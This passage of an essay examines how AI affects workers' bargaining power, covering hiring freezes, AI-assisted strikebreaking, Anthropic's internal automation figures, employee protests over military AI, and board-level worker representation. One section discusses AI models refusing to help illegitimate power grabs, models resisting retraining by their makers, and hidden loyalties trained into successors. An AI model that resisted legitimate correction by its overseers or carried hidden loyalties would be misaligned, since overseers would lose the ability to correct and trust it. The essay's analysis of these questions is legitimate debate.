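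Drago and Laine predict that companies will first stop hiring at entry level, then lay people off in waves that move up the hierarchy, a sequence they call "pyramid replacement". A hiring freeze weakens workers without giving them an obvious moment to fight back, because nobody on the payroll loses a job. People the company never hired can't strike or vote in a union election. Yale's clerical union says it is losing members in much the same way.

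Workers' share of income can fall even while their pay rises. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models this using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with AI. If the elasticity is somewhat above 1, as it is in the model's main estimate, more AI raises wages but raises output faster, so workers' share falls. If it is much higher, wages fall too.

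Suppose a worker produces $100 of output a day and earns $60. AI raises the output to $150 and the pay to $75, so the worker's share falls from 60% to 50%. But if nothing gets made without the worker, a one-day strike now costs the employer $75 after saved wages, up from $40. So workers can gain power to disrupt even as their share of income falls, as long as the AI can't do the work without them.

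Even workers with enough leverage to bargain over automation can't fully control it by bargaining with one firm at a time. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains that people who lose their jobs spend less, and that most of the lost sales are at other firms. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and automating a job saves one of them $30,000 but costs the industry $50,000 in sales. The firm loses only $5,000 of those sales, so it automates. If a union wins $15,000 in severance, and the worker spends $10,000 of it on the industry's products, the firm's saving falls to $15,000 and its share of the lost sales to $4,000. It still automates, even though the ten firms together lose $40,000 in sales. This is another reason to bargain with a whole industry, although some of the lost sales fall on other industries too.

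### Can AI keep a workplace running during a strike?

*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how employers used technology against union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. When the university's graduate workers went on strike, administrators suggested in an email, which was leaked, that generative AI could be used to give students feedback or run discussions. After a backlash, the university denied that it intended to replace strikers with AI, and the researchers found no evidence that it did.

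Older software did more to weaken the strikes. Boston University locked some strikers out of their online course sites, where replacement teachers could find the materials and grades. When Amazon workers struck during the 2024 holiday season, the company said it could shift orders to other sites, and the New York Times reported that it also hired drivers through its gig-work app. Amazon had earlier built a tool to predict which Whole Foods shops might unionise, which could help managers act before anyone called a strike. Reiber and colleagues chose not to seek the employers' side, and Reiber helped organise at Boston University, so their account probably leans towards the workers.

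They also argue that an employer that could replace its strikers with AI would probably have done so well before the strike, so the lack of AI strikebreaking should reassure us less. The workers who are easiest to replace may never strike, or may strike too late, as TikTok's moderators in Berlin did.

AI could weaken a strike even if it doesn't do the job well. If a full stoppage costs an employer $10m a week and AI keeps 60% of the work going, the strike costs the employer only $4m a week. The workers would have to stay out two and a half times as long to do the same damage, with no more savings to live on. Video game performers tried to prevent this with a right to suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike, but few other workers have anything similar.

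### What Anthropic's figures mean for its staff

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its own work AI does. According to its stock-market filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that the filing also says each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports the company's estimate for August that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings for this estimate, and people still supervised the work.

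Even if AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code, the company still could not do without 90% of its engineers, because some code matters much more than the rest. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in October 2025 that having AI write that share of code would less than double engineers' productivity, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

Later evidence broadly supports this. Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The evaluator METR then studied the company from the inside until October. METR estimated, according to Globaia, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though 1.3 or three times would not have been surprising. The pace of progress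 therefore roughly doubled, while the code grew 45-fold.

If engineers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI takes over nine-tenths of that, they save 36% of their time and can get about 1.6 times as much done. They still have to decide what to build, check the results and fix what breaks, and if they all left, that work would stop. But a company with 1,000 engineers could then do the same amount of work with 640, so it has less to fear if some of them resign. It has more to fear if its competitors have also sped up, because then it can't settle for its old output and may want to keep everyone.

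The remaining human work may become more valuable. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This favours experts, but not necessarily programmers, because people in every major occupation completed coding tasks. A biologist who can get software written without an engineer gains from AI, while the engineer loses some bargaining power.

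Choosing what to do next may soon stop being a human speciality. In an internal Anthropic experiment, Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about the next step at difficult points 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic considers a drastic acceleration "imminent", according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

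### How many people would have to leave?

In the earlier example, a firm with 1,000 engineers broke even on dropping a $20m contract if 40 of them would otherwise leave, because replacing each one cost $500,000. If AI helped new recruits or remaining colleagues take over the work within days, that cost might fall to $50,000.

| Cost of replacing one engineer | Departures that match a $20m contract | Departures that match a $200m contract |
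|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 40 | 400 |
| $250,000 | 80 | 800 |
| $100,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| $50,000 | 400 | 4,000 |

If replacing each engineer costs $50,000, 400 of the 1,000 engineers would have to leave for the cost to match even the small contract. Replacing all 1,000 would cost only $50m, which is less than the large contract is worth. This assumes that the firm could rebuild after losing everyone, which OpenAI's directors could not count on in 2023. But AI also makes rebuilding easier, because if AI agents wrote most of the code and can explain it, the firm would keep some of the knowledge that used to leave with the staff.

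AI could either weaken or strengthen the leverage of the few specialists in the example. Losing one would have cost the firm $30m in delay, so losing seven would have outweighed the $200m contract. If AI cut that cost to a tenth as well, the firm would have to lose 67. But if each specialist now directs hundreds of AI agents, losing one might cost $60m, and losing four would be enough.

Leverage may therefore pass from most workers to a few before it disappears. Those few may not use it, because they tend to own the most shares. None of Google's senior researchers, for example, publicly threatened to resign over the Pentagon deal.

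### Can workers secure their gains in time?

Researchers with scarce skills still win concessions from their employers. Google had already dropped DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism from new contracts, and Steinhorn reported on 1 December 2026 that Google was looking to amend existing contracts too. She adds that the technology changes so fast that training replacements may be nearly impossible. Google gives up little by making this concession, so it shows only that the researchers have some leverage.

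Workers could use the leverage they have now to win rules that will outlast it, which is why DeepMind's organisers want a union before the company can claim to have automated their jobs. Laws are the most promising kind of rule. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a Spanish law from 2021 that presumes many delivery riders to be employees. It also entitles workers' representatives to know the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions or decide who gets and keeps a job. Riders can benefit from the law even if they are easy to replace. But it gives workers no veto, so it would not stop a company from automating their work.

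Norway offers some support for this strategy. It had a stable democracy and strong unions before it found oil, which may be why the oil money reached ordinary people. Pensioners are another encouraging case. They have no labour to withhold, but governments in rich democracies seldom dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote.

Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes might not protect people for long. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less to lose by ignoring them. A law is still much harder to undo than a company's promise, because it has to be repealed in public. Collective agreements fall in between. Hollywood's current AI terms run out in 2030, when the writers and actors will have to defend them with whatever leverage they still have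 then.

### Could AI systems refuse instead?

If AI takes over work that people could have refused to do, perhaps the AI should refuse in their place. Anthropic proposes this in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The constitution says that people who seized power illegitimately have traditionally needed "many hands", and that Claude should think of itself as one of them. It says Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It suggests judging whether a use of power is legitimate by asking whether it came about by a fair process, whether courts or voters can still check it, and whether it depends on secrecy.

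AI refusals would differ from human refusals because copies of one model tend to make the same choice. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 helpers and fails if 100 refuse. If each person independently has a 20% chance of refusing, about 200 will refuse, and the plot will almost certainly fail. If the helpers are all copies of one model, and there is a 20% chance that the model refuses, the plot has an 80% chance of getting all the help it needs. Real people influence one another, so they are a less dependable check than the example suggests. A model that reliably refused would be a better check than any army, at least until the plotters found another model or split the work into pieces that each looked harmless.

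The main objection is that an AI's makers control what it refuses to do. A company that trained its model to refuse to help with a coup can train another version that will help. Anthropic's constitution covers its general models, but some of its specialised models follow different rules. In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist when the company legitimately corrects or retrains it. This is reasonable, because a model that fought its makers whenever it disagreed with them would be dangerous if its judgement were poor. But it means that the model's refusals depend on what the company wants. Customers can also apply pressure. Google's contract with the Pentagon requires the company to help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

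Companies could make the refusals harder to remove by requiring several people to approve any change to a model's training and letting outside evaluators check that the model still refuses and has no hidden loyalties. Davidson and his colleagues recommend safeguards of this kind. These safeguards depend on engineers noticing a secret change and blocking or reporting it, but fewer engineers will be involved as AI takes over more of the research. If an executive could tell the current model to train a more obedient successor, the current model's refusal might be the only remaining check.

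## Should employees have this power?

If AI takes away workers' leverage, how much that matters depends partly on whether they should have had it. Critics object that nobody elected these employees, that they act in their own interest, and that the most principled ones leave their work to people with fewer doubts. There is a strong case for letting employees refuse work they think is wrong. The case for letting them decide what a company or government may do with AI is weaker, and depends on whom they answer to.

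### Who decides military policy?

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, thinks companies should leave decisions about military AI to the government. Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, quotes him warning of "corporate executives having de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". Luckey cited Google's withdrawal from Project Maven as an example. He has a commercial interest in this view, since Anduril worked on Maven after Google gave it up. But Emil Michael of the Pentagon makes a similar argument about Anthropic in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), where he objects to any company adding its own policies to what Congress has passed.

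The argument applies even more to employees than to executives, because a board can dismiss executives for their decisions. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in March 2026 that they might approve of one American military operation and disapprove of another, but added, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* (2026).

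The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) answers part of this objection in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*. He agrees that Lockheed Martin should not sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions, but says a company may refuse to sell, or sell only on certain conditions, as long as the government can buy from someone else. Amodei (2026) accepted this in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

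The same distinction applies to employees. An engineer who asks to leave a targeting project decides only for themselves. If thousands of engineers make Google drop the contract, they also decide for colleagues who were happy to do the work, but the Pentagon can still hire Palantir. If the staff of every capable company made their employers refuse, the government might have nobody to buy from, and the refusal would be close to a veto. The democratic objection is therefore strongest when employees have the most influence over military policy.

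Refusing can also cause disruption without being a veto. Peter Wildeford argues in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that the 2018 protest left military analysts without tools they had been promised and forced some programmes to start again. This is a fair point, though Google's nine months' notice gave the Pentagon time to find other suppliers.

Luckey wants these decisions "in the hands of the people", but most of DeepMind's London staff can't vote in American or Israeli elections, and neither can most of the people those countries' forces might target. Refusing to do the work may be the only say the staff have.

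### When the law lags behind the technology

Michael said the United States already had robust surveillance laws that had gone through the democratic process. Amodei replied that those laws still let the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which AI can now combine into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Congress has never voted to allow or forbid that.

A gap in the law gives neither engineers nor the Pentagon the authority to fill it. But it weakens the claim that engineers who refuse to build a system are overriding the voters' choice, because the voters' representatives haven't made one. Refusing also leaves the choice open, while building the system may settle the matter before Congress has debated it.

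Alex Turner's proposal for Google, in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, sensibly treats the employees' rule as a stopgap until elected legislators act. If Congress passed substantial legislation on autonomous weapons or AI profiling, Google's chief scientist and the proposed review body could retire the company's own limits.

Rozenshtein wants Congress to act soon, because only legislation would survive a change of supplier or president. He also tests the argument with different politics. If a future administration wanted AI to help process asylum claims or enforce civil rights law and xAI refused, he thinks the government should be free to drop xAI. His example raises the question of whether people who support Google's protesters would accept the same kind of refusal from xAI's engineers.

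Cullen O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) proposes that the executive branch get congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. But in summer 2026, Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* still described safeguards for military AI as legislative proposals.

### Whose interests do employees serve?

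Employees may also be poor guardians of the public interest because they profit from what their company does. *Employee Participation in Corporate Governance and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Gelter, 2016) argues that when a firm gains by polluting, its employees may benefit just as its shareholders do. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2016) gives the example of Volkswagen, where representatives of employees and unions held half the seats on the supervisory board while the company was cheating on emissions tests. Having them on the board did not prevent the cheating, though this doesn't show that they knew about it.

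Staff at frontier AI companies often own shares, and OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of theirs when they forced Altman's return in 2023. Turner adds that senior people have friendships at work and a self-image tied to the company. On some risks, though, their interests match everyone else's. A catastrophic accident would harm researchers too, so they have a selfish reason to warn about it. They have no such reason to object to the surveillance of foreigners or the low pay of annotators in Nairobi, so on those issues the public would have to rely on their consciences.

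Unions can also protect their members at other people's expense. Suppose a ban on automated cranes saves 1,000 jobs that pay $100,000 a year, but raises what 100 million households pay for goods by $200m a year. The workers keep $100m a year in wages and consumers lose twice that, but each household loses only $2 a year and won't organise over it. Data centres raise a similar problem. Arria reports that residents across the United States have fought their construction over water, electricity bills, noise and air pollution, while some unions want the jobs.

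One reply draws on Galbraith's idea of countervailing power. Executives and shareholders have interests of their own, and the public didn't elect them either. If employees lost their influence, management would usually gain it, not the public. Employees can therefore be a useful check without being impartial, provided others check them in turn. The reply is weaker when employees and management can pass the cost of an agreement on to someone else. A port employer that can charge its customers more has less reason to resist an expensive union rule, so consumers need competition or a regulator to protect them.

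Unions can also bring outsiders into their bargaining. When Los Angeles teachers went on strike in 2019, they made demands that parents' and community groups had helped shape, and won smaller classes and more school nurses as well as higher pay. An AI union could likewise invite annotators or people under automated surveillance to help write its demands. But the union would still decide which demands to drop, just as Turner's petition at Google left out the surveillance of foreigners.

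People affected by AI don't always need workers to act for them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes a local campaign that ended in October 2024, when a town's elected Board of Aldermen removed data centres from its permitted land uses, effectively stopping a project.

### Who takes over when conscientious people leave?

As Hirschman argued, resignations can weaken the critics who stay behind. Resignations may also hand the work to people with fewer scruples. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested whether this happens. They measured participants' willingness to lie for money when it harmed others, then had them compete for jobs. In some groups the jobs were neutral. In others they meant giving a client dishonest advice, which also reduced a donation for treating children with malaria. People who were more willing to lie got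 more of the dishonest jobs, but not more of the neutral ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the number of jobs, so anyone who refused one left it to someone else. Workers could also give up some of their pay to reduce the harm they caused. A person who cared only about results should therefore have wanted the job. Participants with stronger scruples still tended to avoid it, which suggests that they mainly wanted to avoid taking part in the harm themselves.

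But the people who did take the harmful jobs chose to reduce the harm more often than people in beneficial jobs chose to increase the benefit. Schneider and colleagues can't fully explain this, though higher pay may have made generosity easier. A laboratory task is also weak evidence of how people behave after years inside a company.

Refusing objectionable work may still raise the wages employers have to pay for it, even if someone else always takes the job. In Swiss data, Schneider and colleagues found that pay was about 7–15% higher for each standard deviation increase in how immoral people rated an industry. Other differences between industries may explain part of this. But if an AI company with 1,000 engineers earning $400,000 each had to pay them 10% more because of its reputation, it would cost the company $40m a year.

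How much a resignation harms the public also depends on the job. If an engineer who makes a model faster leaves, a less scrupulous successor will probably do much the same work. But a less scrupulous successor to someone who runs safety tests may be more willing to claim to have made a hundred attempts after making only ten.

### Is a seat at the table worth keeping?

The argument against resigning can also justify never resigning. James Thomson (1968), an East Asia specialist who worked in the State Department and White House until 1966, described this problem in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* Officials who doubted the war kept quiet so that they would still have influence over later decisions. Thomson called this the "effectiveness" trap. Those who did speak up also became harmless. Colleagues encouraged George Ball, a senior diplomat, to act as the in-house devil's advocate. Ball could then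 feel that he had fought for what was right, and the others could feel that they had listened, while the war kept growing.

Thomson admitted that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Demis Hassabis could defend keeping his say in Google's decisions in the same way, though he won no binding limits on the Pentagon deal. Turner adds that when someone stays after the company crosses their clearest line, everyone learns to take their next threat less seriously.

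Turner is right that influence depends on being willing to leave, but that doesn't mean people should leave at the first defeat. Someone who stays should decide in advance what would make them leave, and tell the executives who need to know. Otherwise, they can excuse every defeat as something they must accept to have influence later.

### Employees on company boards

Many European countries give employees formal representation on company boards. Economists have usually worried that this would hurt the company. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) quotes a 1979 passage in which Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with control rights would start "eating up" the firm, which would then struggle to raise money from investors.

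A change in German law made it possible to test this. Stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 had to keep giving workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while those founded later generally had to only if they had at least 500 employees. Jäger, Schoefer and a colleague compared companies founded just before and just after that date, which should otherwise have been similar. Their results, and results from other countries, give little support to Jensen and Meckling.

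| Where | What researchers studied | Pay | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Companies founded just before and after the 1994 change | No detectable effect, and probably none above 4% | No fall in investment |
| Finland | A 1991 right to representation in firms with at least 150 employees | Small rise | Higher productivity |
| France | A 2015 law for firms with at least 1,000 employees | No clear effect | More secure jobs |
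| 14 European democracies | Ten major reforms between 1960 and 2019 | No significant effect | No significant effect on productivity or GDP growth |

The French study, *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025), found that fewer people left or lost their jobs and that firms used fewer fixed-term contracts. The comparison of whole countries is the least precise, so it could have missed moderate effects.

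Board seats for workers change little because shareholders can nearly always outvote the workers' representatives, as Jäger and Schoefer point out. For the same reason, the seats probably do little harm, so an AI company could add them without much fear for its finances.

None of these studies measured whether employees changed what a company sold or to whom. The closest evidence is in *Board-level codetermination* (Scholz and Vitols, 2019), which found that German companies with stronger employee representation were more likely to adopt substantive policies such as targets for reducing pollution. This is only a correlation, but it counts against treating Volkswagen as typical.

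British companies covered by the UK Corporate Governance Code can choose weaker arrangements, such as a workforce advisory panel. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies may treat these as token gestures, and doubts that such arrangements will help employees who fear AI. In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed in 2018 that employees elect 40% of the board at companies with revenue above $1bn. Congress has not passed the bill.

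### Making employees' influence accountable

Board seats make representatives answer to the colleagues who elect them. Other arrangements would make employees' influence accountable in different ways.

| Remedy | Who can hold employees to account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elected board seats | Other employees, by voting | Shareholders can outvote them, and outsiders have no vote |
| An ethics body that publishes its decisions | Anyone who reads its reasons | Management can overrule it, and some contracts are secret |
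| An individual right to refuse work | Nobody, but each person decides only for themselves | Someone else may do the work |
| Bargaining that includes communities | The groups that help to write the demands | The union can trade those demands away |

An ethics body's accountability depends on its reporting. The yearly report that Turner proposed would have gone only to Google's AI employees. Publishing a short summary of each decision, without classified details, would let outsiders judge whether the reviewers had protected the public or just the company's reputation.

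An individual right of refusal is the easiest remedy to defend against the democratic objection, because a person who uses it doesn't stop the government from doing anything. It also doesn't require the employee to be right or to speak for anyone else. A refusal burdens the employer and the colleagues who take over the work, so a company could reasonably ask for notice and for evidence that the objection is sincere. Few employees would dare to use the right without protection from losing pay or promotion. Managers might welcome it as a way to move critics off a project without reconsidering the project.

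In medicine, for example, Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets staff with a conscientious objection refuse to "participate" in an abortion. Two midwives in Glasgow asked for a wider right, but in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act covers hands-on treatment, not supervising other staff. A similar rule at an AI company would protect an engineer who refused to adapt a model for targeting, but probably not one who refused to improve the general model that the military also uses. The Act also requires objectors to help when a woman's life is in danger. An AI company could ask for a similar exception, requiring an engineer who objects to a weapons system to help fix a fault that might make it fire at the wrong people.
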